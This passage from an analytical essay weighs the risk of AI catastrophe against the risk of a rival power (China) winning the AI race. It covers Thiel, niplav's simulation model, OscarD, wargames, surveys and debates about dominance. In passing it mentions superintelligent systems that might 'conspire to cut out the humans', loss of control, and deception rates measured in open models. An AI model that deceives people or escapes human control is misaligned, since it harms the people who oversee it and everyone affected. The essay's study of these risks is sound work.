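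His remaining reason is that in the Bible the Antichrist comes first. In the Hoover Institution interview he adds that the world state might then fail, with a communist government in charge when "the AI still goes mad". If so, world government would not even provide safety. If life in a world state is worth 0.4 while it lasts, but half of all such states end in extinction before achieving anything, the average falls to 0.2. But however likely extinction is, the average cannot fall below 0 unless life under the world state is worse than no life at all.

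On this evidence, Thiel considers totalitarian world government more neglected than catastrophe and expects it to come earlier. He finds it at least as frightening, but doesn't say that it is worse.

### A tyranny without a rival state

In Thiel's account, a world state arises when frightened people hand power to an authority that promises to keep them alive. It would not count as rival victory here, because no government conquers the others. According to d'Ancona, in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, Thiel told Ross Douthat in June 2025 that "one-world governance" was the default political answer to existential risks.

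The formula still works if R is the value of a totalitarian world state. But while Aschenbrenner and Amodei think holding back makes a Chinese victory more likely, Thiel sees the danger in the power needed to make everyone hold back. If a global regime for controlling AI chips cut the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points and raised the risk of totalitarian world government by 10, anyone who valued that government below 0.2 would have reason to reject the regime. If it raised the risk of totalitarian world government by only 2 points, rejecting it would make sense only to someone who valued that government below −3, far worse than extinction.

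The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on how likely a particular safety measure is to end in tyranny. Thiel moves quickly from modest controls to total surveillance, but inspecting a few hundred enormous data centres is very different from monitoring every keystroke. His fear is more reasonable in the long run, if better algorithms eventually let people build dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Andreessen also warned that a ban on AI would take a world government, but his position is easier to excuse than Thiel's because he thought the technology harmless, while Thiel says the apocalyptic fears about AI deserve to be taken seriously.

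Thiel also trusts an American victory much less than the other advocates of technological progress discussed here. In the Hoover Institution interview, he calls the United States a natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the *katechon*, a biblical term for the force that holds the Antichrist back. He thinks anti-communism held back a world state during the Cold War. After 1989, he said on Conversations with Tyler, it turned into a project for governing the world. By this reasoning, the coalition of democracies with lasting military superiority that Amodei proposed in 2024 could become the world state Thiel fears.

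Thiel also does not present China as an enemy to beat whatever the risk. He told Conversations with Tyler that if AI helped the United States more than China, Beijing might conclude that time was against it and invade Taiwan within a year or two. He offered this as a question, but it is a reason for the United States to be careful with a lead in AI.

Thiel's recommendation is less clear. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs his argument as a case for accepting more risk from new technology in return for growth. The transcripts partly support this reading. In the Hoover Institution interview, he says that technologies are dangerous but that doing without them is "even more dangerous", because people in an economy that doesn't grow fight over what there is, and their politics becomes more autocratic. If he is right, slowing AI would increase the risk of tyranny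 even without a global regulator. But slowing one technology is not the same as stopping growth, and he doesn't estimate how much extra risk the growth is worth.

Fortune remarks that Thiel's Antichrist, a kindly administrator who talks about safety and ethics, looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Thiel invests in technology and would gain from lighter rules. Neither point refutes him, since governments have often used emergencies to take powers they kept afterwards.

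Thiel's strongest point is that fear makes people careless about what they agree to. Arc quotes his worry that people terrified of a third world war will want "peace at any price" and won't look hard at the details, which makes an unjust peace more likely. A treaty on superintelligence would need inspectors with real powers, and it matters who appoints them, what they may look at and how a country can leave. Well-chosen terms on these points can reduce the risk of tyranny while keeping most of the protection against catastrophe.

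One attraction of MAIM for someone with Thiel's fears is that it needs no world authority, only several independent powers that can each stop the others. But it replaces the danger of a single ruler with a higher risk of war between those powers. Thiel fears that too, and told the Hoover Institution that the world might be "sleepwalking into Armageddon" over Taiwan.

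## Writers who put numbers on the comparison

Most people in this debate say which outcome they fear more without estimating how likely or how bad each one is. In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (July 2024), the pseudonymous blogger niplav estimated both and used a computer to calculate whether racing was better than not racing. The blogger had expected racing to come out worse, but it came out slightly better.

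### A calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum

The post is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. The United States can race China to build it or let China build it alone, or both countries can join an international consortium that builds it slowly. The scale for outcomes runs from 0 for an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or loses its future potential, to 1 for success by the consortium.

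| Who builds it first | Risk of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, with the United States staying out | 15% | 0.85 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1 |

China's risk is higher, niplav estimates, because researchers there pay less attention to misalignment. The gap is only ten points because success may depend mostly on how hard the problem turns out to be, and because a Chinese government that took the danger seriously could impose its view nationwide more easily than Washington could. If the United States stayed out, niplav expects that China would take about four years longer and be somewhat more careful.

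The value of 0.8 for a Chinese success is high, and niplav gives several reasons for it. Most of what humanity could achieve lies in the distant future, and all governments will probably make poor use of it. The post gives a 35% chance that American officials who controlled such AI would ignore the public and keep power for themselves. niplav would not give up a tenth of a lifespan to avoid ordinary life in China, and thinks Xi Jinping seems less malevolent than history's worst dictators, with the glaring exception of the treatment of the Uyghurs.

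These figures are averages from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each value at random from a bell curve 100,000 times and takes the mean. The curve for a Chinese success after a race is so wide that about 5% of it lies below 0, so the average of 0.8 includes some Chinese futures worse than extinction.

The program also draws the year in which each country would succeed. China's dates run one year behind the American ones, but both are very uncertain and the program draws them separately, so the United States finishes first in only about 53% of races. The main result is then easy to check by hand:

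- Racing: 0.53 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.75
- Staying out: 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72

### When the result flips

In the break-even formula, this argument involves almost no trade-off. Racing ends in catastrophe 14.7% of the time, compared with 15% for staying out, because a race makes China more reckless but often puts the safer American project first. Racing also cuts the chance of a Chinese success from 85% to about 38%. Counting that success as a rival victory favors the case for racing, since a country can build something first without dominating anyone.

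If American success counts as 1, the value of a Chinese success (R) is 0.89 without a race and 0.84 after one. The formula uses only one R, but the difference can be converted into catastrophe risk. Chinese success happens in 38% of races, so making it worth 0.05 less lowers the expected value by about as much as 2 extra percentage points of catastrophe risk. The next table adds this loss to the change in catastrophe risk and then varies the inputs.

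| Inputs | Added catastrophe risk, with the extra cost | Averted rival-victory risk | Racing is better if R is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the post | 1.7 points | 47 points | 0.96 |
| American risk in a race is 20%, not 10% | 7 points | 47 points | 0.85 |
| China's risk when it builds alone is 10%, not 15% | 6.7 points | 52 points | 0.87 |
| Catastrophe risk is 60% with a race and 45% without | 16 points | 36 points | 0.56 |

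With R at 0.89, racing is the better choice only in the first row. It is worse if the American risk in a race is above about 16%, or if China's risk when building alone is below about 11%. Nobody can estimate either figure to within five points, so the post shows little beyond its title's claim that racing *can* be better.

The last row uses niplav's own risk estimates instead of the post's figures, which were meant to suit a typical reader. In a comment, niplav put the risk at about 60%, mostly from worlds with a race, and at about 45% without one. On those figures, staying out is worth 0.47 and racing 0.35, which gave niplav good reason to oppose racing despite having made the best-known numerical case for it.

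Racing would look better in every row to someone with a lower opinion of Chinese rule. But the result in the post hardly depends on that opinion. Someone who valued Chinese and American success equally would rate the two courses almost the same, at about 0.81 each.

### The price of an agreement

The blogger also asked how likely the consortium would have to be to succeed for the United States to pursue it instead of racing. With a 10% chance of success, pursuing it was worth 0.748, slightly less than racing at 0.754. With a 20% chance, it was worth 0.774. The blogger reports 20% as the point at which the consortium becomes the better choice, but 20% was only the second value tried, and the true break-even point is between 12% and 13%. The difference matters because a character in the post's closing dialogue finds a 10% chance believable and a 20% chance too high.

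Even a 12% chance of success may be more than talks need to be worth trying. The calculation assumes that if they fail, the United States stays out and China builds the technology alone. One commenter who favours an international project objected that nobody has to stop racing to propose one. If the United States would race after failed talks, and the delay had cut its chance of finishing first from 53% to 50%, a 3% chance of success would be enough to justify the talks.

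Another commenter thought most supporters of a pause would want the United States to resume if China refused to cooperate, so a calculation in which the United States gives up for good does not describe their proposal. A different commenter preferred that the United States build nothing itself and threaten China with conventional force if China kept building. That policy would add a risk of war, which the calculation leaves out.

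### Objections to the model

A commenter who had built a similar model found that racing was bad and had to contort the inputs to reverse the result. The commenter also noted that, in the post, China is certain to finish first if the United States doesn't race. A slower American project might still win. If it carried the same 10% risk as a racing project, it would need only a 24% chance of finishing first to be as good a choice.

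Another critic accused niplav of assuming the conclusion. The critic said people oppose races because they think races reward whoever spends least on safety, yet the post treats safety as mostly a matter of luck. niplav answered that the model does make a race more dangerous, adding five percentage points to China's risk, and that a consortium cuts the American risk from 10% to 2%. Both points are true, but the main result depends on comparing an American project in a race with a Chinese project outside one, and in the model the American project is still safer. A reader who doubts that it would be safer will reach the opposite conclusion.

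The longest exchange was about game theory. The model treats China's behaviour as a fixed response to what America does, whereas both governments might prefer a world in which both go slowly. In a prisoner's dilemma played a known number of times, neither side has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the players never know which round is the last, cooperation can survive. With the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use for the AI race, two states can keep cooperating if each would respond to cheating by racing for ever, and if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. But building superintelligence may be the last round, since a state that expects to win outright by cheating once need not fear punishment afterwards.

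Some commenters wanted a decision theory in which a government treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar government will choose. Others replied that Washington and Beijing are nothing like copies of each other. The blogger admitted not knowing how to quantify any of this and regretted leaving it out.

There was also a complaint that so many guesses give a false impression of precision, and that a plain ranking of outcomes would do as well. The reply was that a ranking can't settle a choice between gambles, because that choice also depends on probabilities. This seems right, since the post's ranking, with any Chinese success far above extinction, is equally compatible with racing and with staying out.

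### How long the American lead is

One commenter objected that the program draws the two countries' dates independently, although something that delays one may also delay the other. If China always finished a year after the United States, give or take a year, the United States would win 84% of races and racing would be worth 0.82. The blogger later linked the dates and reported almost no change, presumably because the link was much weaker than in this example.

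Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at ten times and growing, and equates it with a lead of one to two years. In the model, a lead of that size makes racing look better, but a third course, giving up some speed for safety, looks better still. If the United States took enough care to cut its risk from 10% to 5%, and its chance of finishing first fell from 84% to 75%, the result would be worth 0.84, slightly more than racing at full speed. A commenter had made the same point, which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead. The blogger agreed that shorter timelines and a wider gap could reverse the answer.

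### What a Chinese future would be worth

The 0.8 figure is based on a page of brief remarks. OscarD (2025) examines the same question at length in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* and reaches a more pessimistic answer, although much of the essay is surprisingly favorable to Beijing.

OscarD takes a fairly utilitarian view, which counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live, including any digital minds. There might be trillions of them, so the persecution of minorities this century, though tragic, would be a tiny part of the total. The Chinese Communist Party might also relax, since it polices speech for fear of losing power and would have less to fear if no one could overthrow it. OscarD is far from confident of this, because entrenched dictatorships have seldom relaxed. Superintelligence might also let a planned economy avoid disasters such as the Great Leap Forward.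 Average welfare in such a future could therefore be fairly high.

OscarD argues that Chinese dominance would probably waste most of what the future could offer. Moral progress has often come from people with strange ideas, and liberal societies give them more freedom. For example, a government that has settled every moral question in advance might never notice that it was mistreating digital minds. OscarD blames the political system, not Chinese culture, and cites democratic Taiwan as evidence.

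The essay gives no value for R, and its argument allows a wide range of values. Suppose a pretty good future is worth 10, an excellent one is worth 1,000, and an American lead gives a 10% chance of the excellent one.

| Chance of an excellent future under China | Average value under China | Average value under the United States | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 109 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 60 | 109 | 0.55 |
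| 10% | 109 | 109 | 1 |

In every row, people under Chinese rule would live pretty good lives at worst, but R could still be as low as 0.18. The low R comes from missing out on an excellent future, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei's reason is that people would suffer under the regime. Missing out can't push R below 0, because it is not worse than having no future.

The two bloggers share most of these ethical assumptions, and both care mainly about the very long run. They differ because niplav expects every government to do badly at moral reflection and so thinks it matters little which one leads, while OscarD expects liberal democracies to do much better. OscarD acknowledges that someone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake would put R lower than either blogger does.

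OscarD also thinks a Chinese lead would make catastrophe more likely, because the lead would probably be narrow and both sides would be racing recklessly. OscarD considers the effect on the risk of war too unclear to judge, and concludes that an American lead is better.

One reader replied that some of the most dangerous moral ideas are also more common in the West, such as the belief that certain people deserve eternal punishment, which a government with advanced AI could act on. The reader was torn and might slightly prefer a future dominated by the CCP, despite their family's bad history with the party. A researcher answered with a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. In it, 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans consistently agreed with statements such as "I would create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever." The researchers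 had excluded nearly two-thirds of the original sample, mostly for careless answers, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference.

The exchange does show how R could turn negative. Suppose a Chinese future is worth 0.8 unless its rulers build something like hell, which would be worth −50. A 1% chance of that lowers R to 0.29, and a 2% chance lowers it to about −0.2. But if American rulers were almost as likely to do the same, the future under them would be nearly as bad, and the danger would be a poor reason to help the Americans win.

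### Doubts about American success

In June 2026 a writer on another forum went further, and argued that China will not win the race but that it wouldn't be much worse if it did. Most of the argument concerns the chance of catastrophe. The writer argues that the CCP is preoccupied with keeping power, and that a superintelligence nobody controls would threaten that power as an invading army would. On this view, a low opinion of the party's motives is a reason to trust it more to prevent such a loss of control.

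The writer cites some evidence that Beijing will slow AI for other reasons. Chinese courts have protected workers whom employers wanted to replace with AI, and the government has turned away Nvidia's H200 chips to promote Chinese ones. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. In one test of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%, while the only two American models tested had rates of 47% and 59%.

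This evidence is thin because the test left out the best American systems, and a government may turn down foreign chips because it wants to win later with its own. The writer also accepts that Chinese companies take less care over safety than American ones, and that a Chinese official who found a problem might be punished for reporting it. Still, the claim has large consequences. If we reverse the risks in the Effective Altruism Forum calculation, so that the American project has a 20% risk in a race and the Chinese project has a 10% risk in a race or 5% when it builds alone, racing is better only if R is below 0.76.

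The writer thinks a Chinese victory would not be much worse than an American one, but this does not imply an R close to 1, because the writer expects both outcomes to be bad. The writer expects American companies and officials to keep the gains from AI for themselves, and compares the two futures to a bad hell and a less bad one. If American dominance is worth 0.4 and Chinese dominance 0.35, the two are nearly equal, but both are much worse than a good future. Someone with those values would give up little safety to change which country wins, but a great deal to prevent either from dominating.

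A commenter thought the writer had underestimated how well AI could enforce loyalty to the party. Another preferred the heads of American AI companies to the CCP. The writer replied that the American government would take over the companies before they built superintelligence. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* raises the question of what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. Most of humanity would be non-citizens under both. An American who expects American rule to protect American rights could reasonably put R at 0.3, but a Nigerian or an Indonesian would need to know how each government would treat people who can't vote for it.

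### Losing a race and staying free

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, 2024) came to accept the idea of a Chinese victory by watching people play Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game. Three of the four writers helped design the game and ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, for almost 200 hours in total.

Players usually form four teams, one each for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort between AI capabilities and safety. All teams commit to their choices before any learns what the others have chosen, and they can keep some actions secret. The facilitator decides what happens. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, a roll of the dice usually determines whether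 it is safe, with better odds for teams that have invested in safety.

In quite a few games, the facilitators saw the losing side attack to stop the leader from finishing. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or build the technology together, at least one party usually cheated. Facilitators almost always offered a team that was about to deploy its AI the chance to wait, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players knew the dangers well. Players playing the Chinese government tended to be at least as careful about safety as those playing the American one.

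Gruetzemacher and colleagues live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. They conclude that losing the race would be "a far better outcome" for Western nations than a global or existential catastrophe, if those nations kept their autonomy and values.

The condition about autonomy changes what the sentence means for R. If China builds the most advanced AI first but leaves other countries to govern themselves, the result is a form of coexistence, not a rival victory in the sense used here. So the facilitators are comparing catastrophe with an acceptable outcome, and hardly anyone would disagree with them. They don't say how a permanent Chinese order that ended Western self-government would compare with extinction.

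Their judgment is more useful as advice on how to make losing less terrible. Suppose Chinese rule over other countries is worth 0.3 and being left alone is worth 1. If China promises to leave other countries alone after winning, and the promise has an even chance of holding, coming second is worth 0.65 on average. A country should then accept only half as much catastrophe risk to avoid coming second. The same promise from the American side would give China less reason to attack an American project that was about to succeed. The facilitators regard such an attack as one of the main dangers. Aschenbrenner proposed a guarantee of this kind, but would offer it only once America was sure to win.

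It is hard to see what would make such a promise credible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask what would stop China from breaking it once it had the technology, and think the answer would have to include technical limits built into the AI systems and checked by foreign inspectors. That would require unprecedented cooperation between rivals on their most secret military technology. Each side would also have to accept that a form of government it detests might last indefinitely.

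The games are weak evidence about the real world. The players were mostly Westerners with an interest in AI risk, so the careful Chinese government they portrayed shows how such people imagine Beijing. The facilitators designed the rules, judged the moves and then reported their own impressions, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these limits. The games are better evidence about the temptations of a race, since even players who had come to learn about AI safety gave in to those temptations.

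### What voters and experts fear

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 AI experts and 396 registered American voters. The survey asked about the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, which ranged from misinformation to the collapse of civilisation and included AI giving authoritarian governments an advantage. Asking about likelihood and impact separately avoids the ambiguity in statements such as Amodei's about which danger worries him more.

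Voters thought the risks were more likely and more harmful than experts did, and were more eager to slow AI down. Both groups preferred international oversight to oversight by national governments or companies.

Being more afraid of both outcomes doesn't explain why voters want to go slowly, because it doesn't favour either course. If a voter thinks racing adds twice as much catastrophe risk as an expert does, and also thinks it averts twice as much rival-victory risk, the two should make the same choice at any given R. To differ from experts, voters would have to fear the dangers of haste more than the dangers of delay, or doubt that haste does much to keep authoritarian governments behind. Their support for international oversight fits both explanations.

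Polls that ask people to choose between making AI safe and keeping ahead of China come closer to measuring the trade-off, but they don't state the odds, so each respondent has to guess them. Someone who answers "safety" may think that Chinese dominance is tolerable or that China is too far behind to win. If the question stated the odds, each answer would set a limit on R.

### The chance of a lasting world tyranny

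Long before the current debate, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate appears in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

Caplan's estimate depends heavily on whether independent countries survive. If their number did not fall, he put the chance at 0.1%, because people in a closed society can compare it with others and its rulers have to compete. If only one country remained, he put it at 25%. Thiel has much the same fear, and Caplan's reasoning gives some support to Hook's argument that tyranny would last longer once it had no foreign rivals.

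His event is as lasting as rival victory and at least as bad, but the world government could arise from a treaty, a revolution or an American coup as easily as from Chinese conquest, and it need not involve AI. Spread evenly over a thousand years, 5% comes to about 0.05% per decade, though anyone who expects superintelligence soon would put much more of the risk in the next few decades. Even if the whole 5% were due to China and racing could remove all of it, racing would be worth at most 5 added percentage points of catastrophe risk at R = 0 and at most 10 at R = −1.

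A more recent figure looks much higher, but it covers a broader set of outcomes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged 24 risks over 2025 to 2030. They thought five of them, including "power centralization", had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a monopoly that overcharged its customers could meet the financial threshold without any government falling under foreign rule.

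Estimates of who will build advanced AI first also differ from Caplan's because a Chinese project that comes first must still get through several stages before it amounts to a rival victory. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that China builds superintelligence first, an 85% chance that it keeps control, a 30% chance that its lead is decisive, a 50% chance that it uses the lead to rule other countries, and a 50% chance that its rule then becomes permanent. Even in this dangerous world, the chance of rival victory is about 3%, so a race certain to prevent it could justify at most 3 added percentage points of catastrophe risk, unless R is below 0.

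## What the texts share, where they differ, and whether their premises hold

The table compares the main texts discussed so far, including what each requires of R, the value of rival victory. Entries marked "inferred" seem to follow from what the writer states but are not stated outright.

| Text | Stated chance of catastrophe | Claimed effect of a lead on that chance | Badness and permanence of rival victory | Form of argument | Weakest claim about R that supports the conclusion |
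|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | Near zero (inferred) | None stated | A "much darker" vision; no claim of permanence | No trade-off (inferred) | Below 1 (inferred) |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | None in 2024; about 5% over 20 years in 2023 | A two-year lead lowers it | Could last "billions of years", but could also be mild | No trade-off if the lead is long (inferred) | Below 1 with a long lead, lower with a short one (inferred) |
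| Altman, 2024 | None stated | A democratic lead keeps risks small | Autocrats would "cement" their power | No trade-off (inferred) | Below 1 (inferred) |
| Amodei, 2024 | None in the essay | None stated | "Too terrible to contemplate"; permanence not stated | Unacknowledged trade-off (inferred) | Depends on how much risk fast scaling adds (inferred) |
| Vance, 2025 | None stated | None stated | "Enslaved"; permanence not stated | A question without a conclusion (inferred) | None (inferred) |
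| White House, 2025–26 | None stated | None stated | Loss of economic and military benefits; permanence not stated | No trade-off (inferred) | Below 1 (inferred) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | None in the paper | Racing for a monopoly raises it | Superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage" | Trade-off between a monopoly and war (inferred) | Depends on whether sabotage would work (inferred) |
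| Amodei and Anthropic, 2026 | 25% that AI goes "very badly", which may include milder disasters | A lead buys time for safety | A country that falls behind may never catch up | No trade-off if controls on China pay for the slowdown (inferred) | Below 1 in that case, otherwise lower (inferred) |
| Thiel, 2024–26 | None stated | Not discussed | World tyranny "at least as scary" as other dangers, with no exit | Trade-off (inferred) | Depends on how often safety rules end in tyranny (inferred) |
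| niplav, 2024 | 10% for an American project in a race, 15% for a Chinese one alone | Racing cuts the total from 15% to 14.7% (inferred) | Worth 0.85 without a race, 0.8 after one | Almost no trade-off (inferred) | Below 0.96 (inferred) |

Only niplav gives enough numbers to calculate the last column. For most of the others, the value depends on how they think a lead affects the risk of catastrophe. If a lead adds nothing to that risk, anyone who prefers an acceptable outcome to a rival's victory can agree with them. None of them writes that extinction would be better than a rival's rule, though Thiel's comparison comes close. As Andreessen's essay shows, strong language is a poor guide to what an argument depends on.

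The writers disagree about what should happen to the loser. Aschenbrenner would leave the Chinese Communist Party in charge of China, Amodei hopes that free information will weaken it, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't want anyone to win a monopoly.

Most of the arguments for racing rely on one or more of four premises: that the leader in AI gains lasting dominance, that China is trying to build superintelligence, that the leader will use its lead to make AI safe, and that victory by a democracy prevents authoritarian rule. If the leader won't use its lead for safety, racing adds more catastrophe risk than its advocates suppose. If any of the other three premises is false, racing does less to prevent authoritarian rule than they suppose.

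### Expecting both dominance and catastrophe

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' views into three groups. Under the *dominance doctrine*, whoever builds superintelligence first overpowers everyone else. Under the *extinction doctrine*, people lose control of superintelligence. Under the *replacement doctrine*, AI takes over much human work without upsetting the balance of power or endangering humanity.

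Amadori and colleagues observe that many experts who mainly hold the dominance doctrine also expect a significant chance of catastrophe. They give two examples, Aschenbrenner and Amodei, but do not count how many experts hold both views. In the passage they quote, Aschenbrenner warns that superintelligent systems might one day "conspire to cut out the humans", but he gives no probability. Amodei said in an interview that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" was perhaps 10–25%. That range, like his later figure of 25%, may include some risk of a rival's victory, since it covers misuse and conflict as well as loss of control.

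Other material in the paper supports the observation better. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so Altman had publicly accepted this danger a year before he left it out of his two futures. According to a list on Wikipedia that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, Hendrycks put the chance of extinction at 80% in 2023, up from 20% in 2021, which makes his opposition to a race for monopoly easy to understand.

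Fears of authoritarian victory and of catastrophe usually start from the same forecast, that AI will soon improve itself very quickly, so it is not surprising that people hold both. They differ on whether AI's makers can keep control of it. Scott Alexander noted that keeping control is harder if AI improves fast enough to make a short lead decisive.

Amadori and colleagues also cite Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of the replacement doctrine, because much of it describes rapid scientific progress in a world with a familiar political order. But the essay's plan for a coalition of democracies belongs to the dominance doctrine. If powerful AI leaves the political order roughly as it is, a lead may not last, whether the coalition or China holds it.

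### Does the leader gain lasting dominance?

Amodei makes the best argument that it does, which is that each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a lead may grow by itself. AI systems might also design better chips to overcome a shortage of computing power. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence might then produce a "wonder weapon" able to get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. A country that cannot send a launch order has lost its nuclear deterrent even if all its missiles are intact.

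The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. His chapter, "One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution", appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile launchers and get missiles through defences, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. He and other sceptics also point out that a brilliant design still has to go through procurement and production.

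Fearon's argument is strong because the attacker has to succeed almost completely. If an attack destroys 99% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, six are left, enough to destroy several cities. A leader would also have to trust a system that nobody had tried in a real war.

Fearon is less convincing when he asks how anyone can define something that "we cannot currently conceive of". Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine. This reply is a reason not to rule out that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, but it doesn't show that it probably could.

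LawAI argues that the winner of the race will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if AGI undermines deterrence, it gravely threatens international security whoever wins. A supporter of racing can accept both points and still care who wins, because the danger can be worse for one side than the other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a small lead in AI may not be enough for one country to dominate another. If AI capabilities came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Staying far ahead is hard if a rival can steal the leader's models. They say that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and that only level 5 protects against the most determined attacks by well-resourced states.

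Anthropic made a forecast of this kind in a pitch to investors, saying that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles (TechCrunch, quoted by Amadori and colleagues). ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were only six to seven months behind in 2026, which counts somewhat against the forecast, though the later cycles have barely begun.

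Even a large lead is useful only to a country that is willing to exploit it. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks advocates of racing what happens after they win. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year or two before China, and China's leaders see that it is possible and start their own crash programme. The United States could hack Chinese laboratories on a huge scale, bomb them, sell China a licence, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until China caught up. Gwern thinks governments would probably choose the easiest stopgap.

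Gwern compares this with the American position after 1945. Dropping atomic bombs on Moscow might have preserved the nuclear monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it, and the Soviet Union soon had its own bomb. Asking the AGI for a better idea doesn't help if the government has already refused to carry out the only plans that would work.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei would both offer China a share of AI's benefits if it stopped competing, and would back the offer with overwhelming military strength. But the offer is persuasive only if China believes it can't catch up, or that the United States would use force to stop it.

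A better answer for a supporter of racing is that the United States doesn't need to dominate anyone. If it builds superintelligence first, does nothing with its lead and lets China catch up, the two countries coexist, which counts as an acceptable outcome. Racing would still have prevented China from being the only country with superintelligence. This goal is more modest than Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's, and a country can achieve it by staying roughly level with its rival, so it may not have to go as fast as possible.

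The doubts about dominance apply to China as well. Suppose racing lowers the chance that China builds superintelligence first by 30 percentage points and raises the risk of catastrophe by 6 points. If coming first would always let China dominate the world, racing is better when R is below 0.8. If it would do so only one time in five, racing lowers the risk of a rival victory by just 6 points and is better only when R is below 0.

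### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, examined this claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues report his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found no support for the story in Chinese public statements or in public evidence about investment. But Amadori and colleagues quote a passage in which he calls it plausible that a leader in AI could at some point hold its advantage indefinitely. He disagrees with the advocates of racing mainly about what China is trying to do.

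In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim wrote a further paper on the subject, *When the chips are down*, about technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues cite it to support their claim that the technology industry does much of the lobbying for racing. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. But an industry can also gain from a true warning, so the evidence about China matters more than the motives of those who give it.

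Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers were giving away many advanced models. They would expect much more secrecy in a real race. According to a critique by the journalist Garrison Lovely, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI without citing any evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, mentions this critique in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. He thinks China's leaders care mostly about particular applications of AI and treat it as one priority among many.

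There is evidence on the other side. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba's chief executive had called AGI the company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies aiming for superintelligence. According to an NBC News headline in October 2025, people in China were beginning to discuss superintelligence. A company's ambition does not establish government policy, but the Chinese government could take over a company's project once it saw the military value. A secret state programme might also leave few public traces, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to how China behaves "in public".

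Chinese companies' practice of giving models away is also ambiguous evidence. It would be odd if China expected its best model to bring it world dominance, but it makes sense for companies that are behind and want users.

On this evidence, China is competing hard in AI but probably wasn't running a national race to superintelligence when these writers examined it. How China would respond matters more for an American decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it unrealistic to be certain that a rival will race, but the case for racing does not need certainty. The next table combines two rows of results from the model by Roussel and colleagues, one in which the rival races whatever happens and one in which it races only if the first country does.

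| Chance that the rival races whatever happens | Added catastrophe risk | Averted rival-victory risk | Racing is better if R is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.8 points | 9.5 points | −0.46 |
| 25% | 11.9 points | 12.4 points | 0.04 |
| 50% | 8.9 points | 17.3 points | 0.49 |
| 80% | 5.2 points | 23.1 points | 0.78 |

In this model, someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction can reasonably favor racing if they see a 25% chance that China will race regardless. Someone who values Chinese dominance at 0.7 would need to be about 70% sure that China will. So two people who agree about the technology and about how bad Chinese dominance would be can still disagree about racing because one is more pessimistic about China's plans.

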